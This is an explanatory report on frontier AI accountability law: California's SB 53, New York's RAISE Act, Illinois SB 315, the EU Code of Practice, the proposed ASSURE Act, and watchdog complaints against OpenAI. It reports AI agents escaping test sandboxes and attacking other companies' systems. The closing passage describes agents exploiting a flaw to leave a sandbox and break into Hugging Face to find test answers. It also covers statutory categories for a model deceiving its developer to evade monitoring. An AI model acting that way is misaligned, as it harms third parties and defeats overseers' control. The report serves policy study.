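# Accountability for frontier AI safety: transparency duties, penalties and remedies

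## What accountability for frontier AI means

Accountability for frontier AI is the set of legal arrangements that make the developers of the most capable AI models answer to governments, courts and the public for how they handle severe risks. These developers are a small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that train general-purpose models with very large amounts of computing power. The risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on accountability since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the same companies. A much stricter bill, the ASSURE Act, came before California's legislature in December 2026.

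Each of these laws has to supply a standard for the developer to meet, information on whether the developer met it, somebody with the authority to judge, and a consequence for breaching it. A strict standard achieves little if only the developer knows about a breach, or if no official can act on a well-documented one.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, divides the links in the chain of accountability between the developer and the state. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which is its own plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. The developer therefore writes the standard, and it also supplies most of the information, through a report with each new model and notices to the state of any "critical safety incident".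 The state acts only afterwards, when the Attorney General can sue and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The company under scrutiny is thus responsible for half of the chain, and much of the reform effort of late 2026 aims to change that.

### What a duty demands and what a breach costs

A law can require transparency, and a penalty can follow when a company fails to provide it. A legislature has to decide both what to require and what happens when a company doesn't comply, so the common framing of the policy choice as transparency versus penalties is confused.

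A procedural duty requires the developer to do or disclose something about safety, such as publishing a plan, without setting how safe the model must be. A substantive duty requires the developer to meet a standard of safety or care, such as not releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The mildest consequence of breaching either duty is publicity, which leaves customers, investors and journalists to respond as they choose. A penalty is money the developer pays the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. A remedy is a measure that a court or regulator orders to repair or prevent harm, such as compensation for victims, an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) or the withdrawal of a model.

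Any demand can go with any consequence. The table sorts four real rules by whether a breach can lead to a fine.

| | A breach can bring a fine | A breach brings no fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural duty** | California's SB 53: a large developer fails to publish its safety framework | New York's RAISE Act, as amended: a smaller frontier developer releases a model without the transparency report |
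| **Substantive duty** | New York's RAISE Act, as first passed: a developer releases a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Negligence law: a developer fails to take reasonable care and must compensate the people it injures |

Under SB 53, a developer whose model never hurts anybody can owe the state money because a document is missing or misleading. The same is true in New York, where repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a transparency report before or alongside a new model, but its clause on fines names only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes nothing therefore breaks the law but owes no fine under that clause. Members of the public can't sue over the violation either, because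 the act creates no private right of action. It does leave rights and remedies under other laws intact, so a violation may still have some legal consequences.

The bottom row concerns safety itself. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, in June 2025, the act banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and backed the ban with far higher fines than today's. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends a good deal on how careful the developer was, so Future of Privacy Forum's label for the ban, "strict liability", is misleading. Strict liability means paying for harm however careful one was. Negligence law, by far the oldest safety standard of the four, has no fine. A careless developer pays the people it injures, but pays nothing if it happens to injure nobody.

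Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* describes SB 53's catastrophic-risk standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", which would make the statute more than procedural. The text gives this reading only modest support. The legislature's opening findings mention due care as something collective safety will partly depend on, but none of the operative duties forbids the release of a dangerous model. Courts can instead evaluate whether a large developer complied with its own framework. The duty is therefore only as specific as the framework, though a firm promise in it not to release a certain kind of model would come close to a substantive duty.

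### Why frontier models are a hard case

Much of what regulators have learned from decades of overseeing cars and medicines applies poorly to frontier AI. One reason is that the developer of a frontier model holds most of the relevant information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. Some of the risk also arises before release, while a company is using a new model internally, and outsiders learn of this use only if the company or one of its employees tells them. A regulator writing a detailed safety standard would have to get much of the expertise from the companies it regulates.

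The harms that most worry legislators are also rare and very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. Nobody wants to learn about these events the way road-safety agencies learn from thousands of crashes a year, and a company that caused one might not have the money to pay for it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how probable such harms are, but argue that policy should draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries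 rather than wait for observed harms.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in regulating a fast-changing technology. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave the public exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandated transparency is therefore the right place to start, since the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That seems right as an argument against detailed technical rules, but it is much weaker against a broad standard such as reasonable care, which courts have applied to many new machines without waiting for legislation on each one.

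### Who counts as a frontier developer

Coverage under all of these laws depends on the computing power used to train a model, and most add a financial test for the strictest duties. In SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

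| Law | Models within its reach | Who bears the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | developers with over $100 million in computing costs |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | as in California | as in California |
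| Illinois SB 315 | as in California | developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| California AB 1, the ASSURE Act (a bill) | more than 10^25 operations | developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| EU AI Act | all general-purpose models | providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's switch from a test based on computing costs to one based on revenue. The change matters because a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' dollars but sells very little escapes the strict duties under a revenue test, though it would not under AB 1's spending test. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws reach any developer whose models are available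 to users in those states, wherever it is based. That includes practically every major developer in the world. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research.

Computing power is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, but it is a rough one. Shortly after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. More efficient training could also allow more capable, riskier models to stay below the threshold. Crowell cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but that count is a poor guide to the number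 of dangerous models if efficiency keeps improving. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

### From SB 1047 to the ASSURE Act

The European Union legislated before any American state. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The requirement to mitigate risks is closer to a substantive duty than anything in California's SB 53 or in New York's RAISE Act as amended. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

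California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. According to the official digest, reproduced by the bill tracker LegiPlex, the bill would have imposed duties tied to the risk that a model would cause or enable "a critical harm" and required a yearly outside audit from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. He wanted policy to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and asked three academic leaders to help provide one: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

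The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any bill, but its reasoning shaped what followed. Bommasani and colleagues argued, with the internet as their main example, that early choices about a technology tend to stick, so doing nothing also has lasting effects. Because public evidence on frontier AI is thin, they thought the law should first produce more of it by requiring companies to publish information to a clear standard, protecting employees who speak up, shielding outside researchers who test models from legal retaliation, and collecting reports of things that go wrong. Under this approach, which they called "trust but verify", government relies on the industry's expertise but has the results checked independently. They drew the argument for independent checks from case studies of consumer products and energy companies.

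Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after the veto. The new law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to submit to an audit, so it fulfills the "trust" half of the formula more fully than the "verify" half. Future of Privacy Forum lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 dropped, including audits, a mandatory shutdown capability, safety requirements before training, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties tied to the cost of computing. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

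New York moved towards the same model from a stricter starting point. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Text like California's replaced much of the original, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market and hoped their laws would create a national standard,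 Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. They acted against the wishes of the Trump administration, which has treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle in a race with China, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

A run of incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, changed the direction of policy. The best known was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which noted that some of this hacking had gone undetected for months. It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on auditors stationed inside the laboratories, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and a broader definition of reportable incidents.

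The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its central recommendation is that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". This would take the first step in accountability, setting the standards, away from developers. The report also calls for independent testing throughout development and for state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

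Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. In support of the bill, her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. Much of what the public knows came from voluntary company disclosures. Although this argument comes from the bill's sponsor, it identifies a serious problem, since SB 53's main purpose was to produce evidence. AB 1 would keep SB 53's disclosure duties and add state-assigned evaluators and emergency orders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full bill and supports it, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

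Bauer-Kahan's office describes the additions as substantive requirements, which is true of some but may not be true of others. A duty to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it is procedural, because a developer can fulfill it by assessing the model, even if it finds the model dangerous and does nothing about it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would have to "assess and address" severe threats, and the requirement to address them would make the standard substantive.

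Much of what California gave up after the 2024 veto has since been adopted or proposed again. New York has the 72-hour deadline, Illinois has the audits, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 has recommended the power to shut models down. Part of the industry has also moved in this direction. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) asks governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release. The largest obstacle may be the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would, for three years after enactment, preempt (displace) state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it yet.

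## Published safety frameworks and model reports

Nearly all American experience with mandatory disclosure of frontier AI risks comes from California, where SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. SB 53 relies on documents that developers write about themselves: a safety framework, a report on each new model and an explanation of any important change to the framework.

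### The disclosure cycle under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that every framework must cover. The central ones are how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. Others include the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the danger that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the statute sets no minimum standard for the approach. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and its framework would still cover the subject.

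Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a model report, which the statute calls a transparency report, before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments under their frameworks, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that most of them already publish with a new model.

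A developer must publish a model report only when it releases a model to third parties. For models in internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. This leaves a large gap in what the public can see, because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but a month after the attack it said the law should go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

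A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A developer could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule, and tell the public a few weeks later. A court might decide that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but the statute does not settle this.

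### How a promise becomes enforceable

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which makes the commitments in a published framework legally enforceable. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to sell any model above a certain level of hacking ability until an outside team has tested the model's safeguards. Before 2026, a developer that skipped the test risked mainly embarrassment, but now it would break state law, even though no legislator decided that such a test was necessary.

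The statute also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so it seems to cover blog posts, interviews and testimony. As with the other duties, however, the clause on fines names only large developers.

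A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so sincerity alone does not protect an executive who never checked the facts. The exception covers only statements, so a company that breaks its own framework after honestly misreading it has no good-faith defence in the text, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

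SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not give any official routine access to that version. The Attorney General would presumably have to demand it in an investigation, which requires some reason to suspect that the redacted passages matter.

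### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The two other states copied most of California's wording and differ from it only in a few phrases and dates. In the European Union, the documents are written mainly for a regulator rather than the public.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework duty starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, for companies that sign |
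| **Content of the framework** | how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "in detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten | as in California | risk scenarios, criteria for acceptable risk, safety mitigations |
| **Who receives the risk assessment of a new model** | the public, in summary | the public, in summary | the public, in a machine-readable summary | the EU's AI Office, before release |
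| **Who can add disclosure duties** | the legislature | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | the legislature | the Commission can demand information and access to models |

The phrase "in detail" comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* suggests that the change from California's "approaches" to New York's "handles" may make no practical difference. That is probably right, but the comparison leaves out "in detail", which matters more. A one-paragraph description of how a company handles a bioweapons risk could satisfy California and fall short in New York. New York's new office may also write rules, including ones that add publication requirements or make developers send it their frameworks, so the state can respond to thin documents without passing another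 law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries in a model report to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier to compare companies, but only where they measure the same things. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the act takes effect in two stages. As a result, the model-report duty appears to start in 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework on which the report's risk summaries depend. This will make little difference to developers that already have a framework for California. The Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents, which fills part of the gap that California's redaction rule leaves.

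In Europe, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how a company can meet them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that signing is voluntary and that a provider may show compliance in some other way. A signatory must give the AI Office a model report before putting the model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, it must also reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

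The EU Code also requires more specific content than California does. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also set criteria for how much risk it will accept and decide whether a model meets them before going ahead. A company may well write one document for both jurisdictions. The research organisation METR has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. If a company adopts such a document as its California framework, California's Attorney General can enforce commitments the company made to comply with the EU Code.

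### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Publishing a document does not by itself make anyone safer. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil study disclosure laws that range from nutrition labels to reports of toxic emissions. They call such laws "targeted transparency": a government makes organisations publish standardised, comparable information about particular products or practices to serve a defined public purpose. These laws work only if the information reaches people who can use it, those people change what they do, and the discloser notices the change and responds by improving.

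Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the standard example of a disclosure law that worked. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants with window cards showing an A, B or C from their latest inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that revenue rose by about 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Inspection scores also rose. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. It seemed that diners used the cards to choose where to eat, kitchens became cleaner in response, and fewer people fell ill as a result.

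The last and most important of these findings has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and new data on the illnesses that doctors must report to the state. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the southern part of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards with or without the cards. They also ran the same test on other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. The revenue figures are still evidence that diners paid attention. The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, since inspectors knew that a point or two could decide a restaurant's grade.

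Frontier AI is a harder case than restaurants in almost every respect. Government inspectors graded the restaurants in Los Angeles, whereas under SB 53 developers assess themselves. Diners can compare letter grades, but two safety frameworks may use different thresholds, tests and words for the same danger. California's legislators wrote in their findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law they passed lets each company choose its own standards. Someone who eats in a dirty restaurant bears the risk personally, while a company that buys access to a dangerous model benefits from it and leaves most of the catastrophic risk to other people. Customers are therefore unlikely to punish a poor framework the way diners punish a poor hygiene grade.

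The readers who matter are more likely to be watchdog groups, journalists, researchers, investors and, above all, the Attorney General. The law is still worth taking seriously, since a few expert readers backed by a credible threat could do more than millions of consumers, but this means disclosure depends heavily on enforcement. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody will be able to run even a flawed version of the hospital study for AI. The evidence has to come from the intermediate steps: how much developers disclose, who reads it, and what happens when a reader finds a problem.

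### What developers disclose now

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score each company's disclosures about its flagship model on 100 indicators, worth one point each, covering how the company built the model, what it can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, reported an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

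The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the decline, because the researchers also changed some of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index also measures openness in general rather than safety, so IBM's 95 does not mean that IBM has the best plan for preventing catastrophes. The most useful finding for a legislator may be that the large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, publicity alone will raise disclosure only to a mediocre level. The scores date from December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for measuring the law's effect.

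In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Other graders might have chosen more lenient criteria, but without these limits and thresholds, companies' promises are harder to check. A prosecutor could much more easily show that a company broke a promise to pause at a specified capability than a promise to take "appropriate measures".

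### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. The Midas Project read the policy as requiring safeguards to stop any such model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release.

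OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Tests, it said, had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. OpenAI admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disputed the defence, saying the relevant documents did not look ambiguous.

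The dispute exposes a problem with the 30-day rule. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish. If it changed the meaning, that may have been a material modification, which requires a new version of the framework and a justification. When a company clarifies its rules on the day it needs them to be lenient, there is reason to suspect that it has changed them. But the case is harder to decide because the proxy tests give OpenAI some evidence that its condition was not met, and the Midas Project could not examine the model.

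The second accusation, made in September, rests on simpler facts. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place every new model in a tier from one to three for each of four risk categories. Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The four categories are the same as the EU Code's, so OpenAI may be facing an accusation under California law over a promise shaped by European rules.

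OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer May document explained how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements. That is a reasonable answer for cyber risk, where OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the older policy's highest level. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, which the older policy does not assess, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI never assessed that risk, it seems to have broken its framework. If it did but left the assessment out of the system card, it probably failed to publish a summary that SB 53 requires. OpenAI could still argue that the May document was never its binding framework, or that other parts of the system cards covered the same material. No court has ruled on either argument.

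In February, the California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, but as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which added that the office was "continuing to more broadly monitor" the industry's compliance with California laws. The state sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

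The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Unfair-competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of the case. The department also alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. This is one of the central allegations, and it resembles a false-statement claim.

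In Fung, Graham and Weil's terms, someone read the disclosures and acted on them, and the company responded mainly by defending itself. The state took no visible step until after a cyberattack. The watchdog's work was still useful, because anyone can now check the gap between OpenAI's May promise and its later system cards, which would have been impossible without a published framework. But this is weak evidence for or against disclosure, since it covers only one year of one law and most of the attention was on one company.

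### Objections

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, has described the minimum standard in SB 53 as very low: adopt a plan of your choice, be honest about it and don't violate it. A developer's lawyers can weaken that standard further by removing anything specific from the plan. A promise of "robust evaluation" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of outside testing within 60 days. The law therefore rewards vague plans. Vague wording can also help a company answer a complaint, as when OpenAI appealed to ambiguous wording in February.

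This tactic has limits. The Attorney General can sue over a document that does not comply with the statute, and a framework that mentions some of the ten subjects only vaguely might not comply. New York's requirement for detail will make such a case easier from January. A company that deletes specific promises from its existing framework will also have to publish the change and justify it. Even so, the objection is largely correct about SB 53 on its own. The better answer is a minimum standard not written by the developer, as the governor's November report recommends and the EU Code partly provides.

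A related worry is that developers can loosen their frameworks by editing them, as they did well before SB 53. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. SB 53 still lets a company make such a change at any time. The company must publish its reasons, and the ban on misleading statements applies to them, so it cannot present a commercial decision as a scientific one. It also remains liable for anything it did in breach of the old version. But it could lawfully give a frank justification, such as "our rivals have stopped doing this". Requiring publication before a change takes effect, rather than up to 30 days later, would at least give regulators and customers time to object.

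Only the constitutional objection could lead courts to strike down parts of these laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), courts are more lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services. California has recently lost two cases on compelled disclosure before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses report on the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

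A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is just as much a matter of opinion. Experts disagree about whether a given model would help someone build a weapon, and the state is making the company take a public position on it. Sending the reports to an official in confidence might not solve the problem, since the reports in *NetChoice* went only to the Attorney General and the court still treated them as compelled speech.

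The two California laws concerned opinions about other people's lawful expression, and the court saw them as a way to press companies to censor it. SB 53 concerns physical dangers from a company's own product, so its disclosures are much closer to the safety information that governments have long required from drug and chemical makers. It also lets developers decide the content of their frameworks. The argument for treating SB 53 differently seems the stronger one, although it is less secure on weapons, because the danger there lies in information that the model gives its users.

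Some of the duties are also more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. A rule against misleading the public about a product is ordinary fraud law, and a duty to follow a safety framework regulates conduct rather than speech. The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is the most likely to be struck down. If that happened, SB 53's severability clause would keep the rest of the act in force, including the duty to comply with the framework, but outsiders such as the Midas Project would have much less material for detecting breaches.

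## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Safety frameworks and model reports cover what a developer plans and what it finds before a release, but they contain little about what goes wrong, especially inside the company. To bring these problems to light, SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state and protects whistleblowers from retaliation. The company decides whether an event was serious enough to report, and often only an employee can reveal that it decided wrongly.

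### What a developer must report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". In the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, the term covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
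- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

Late amendments limited some of these categories to events that cause harm, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. As a result, if a foreign government copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state unless somebody got hurt. Only the deception category can give an early warning, and a case must meet every part of its definition to qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define the term identically.

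### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | Ordinary deadline | Emergency deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, any appropriate authority |
| **New York RAISE Act, as amended** | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours, on the same test as California | Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, any appropriate authority |
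| **EU Code of Practice** | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **California AB 1 (a bill)** | 24 hours | one hour, if lives are at imminent risk | the state; in an emergency, an authority |

What starts a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. California's period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that it has not discovered one until it has established every part of the definition, including the increase in catastrophic risk. New York leaves less room for this argument. According to Gluck, its 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under the EU Code, the period starts when the company learns of its model's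 involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, whereas California's SB 53 only allows a developer to amend its first report.

California's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, events outside the deception category count only if some harm has already happened and more is on the way. A developer that foresees a first injury therefore has no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

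The report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public. It can pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

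The public will see almost none of this. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's only regular output is an anonymised, combined summary, which it will send to the legislature and the governor each year from January 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report might describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. But because only a handful of companies have to report, a summary that hides which of them had an accident may be too vague for the others to learn much from it.

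### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of this definition came in summer 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, apparently without having been told to look there.

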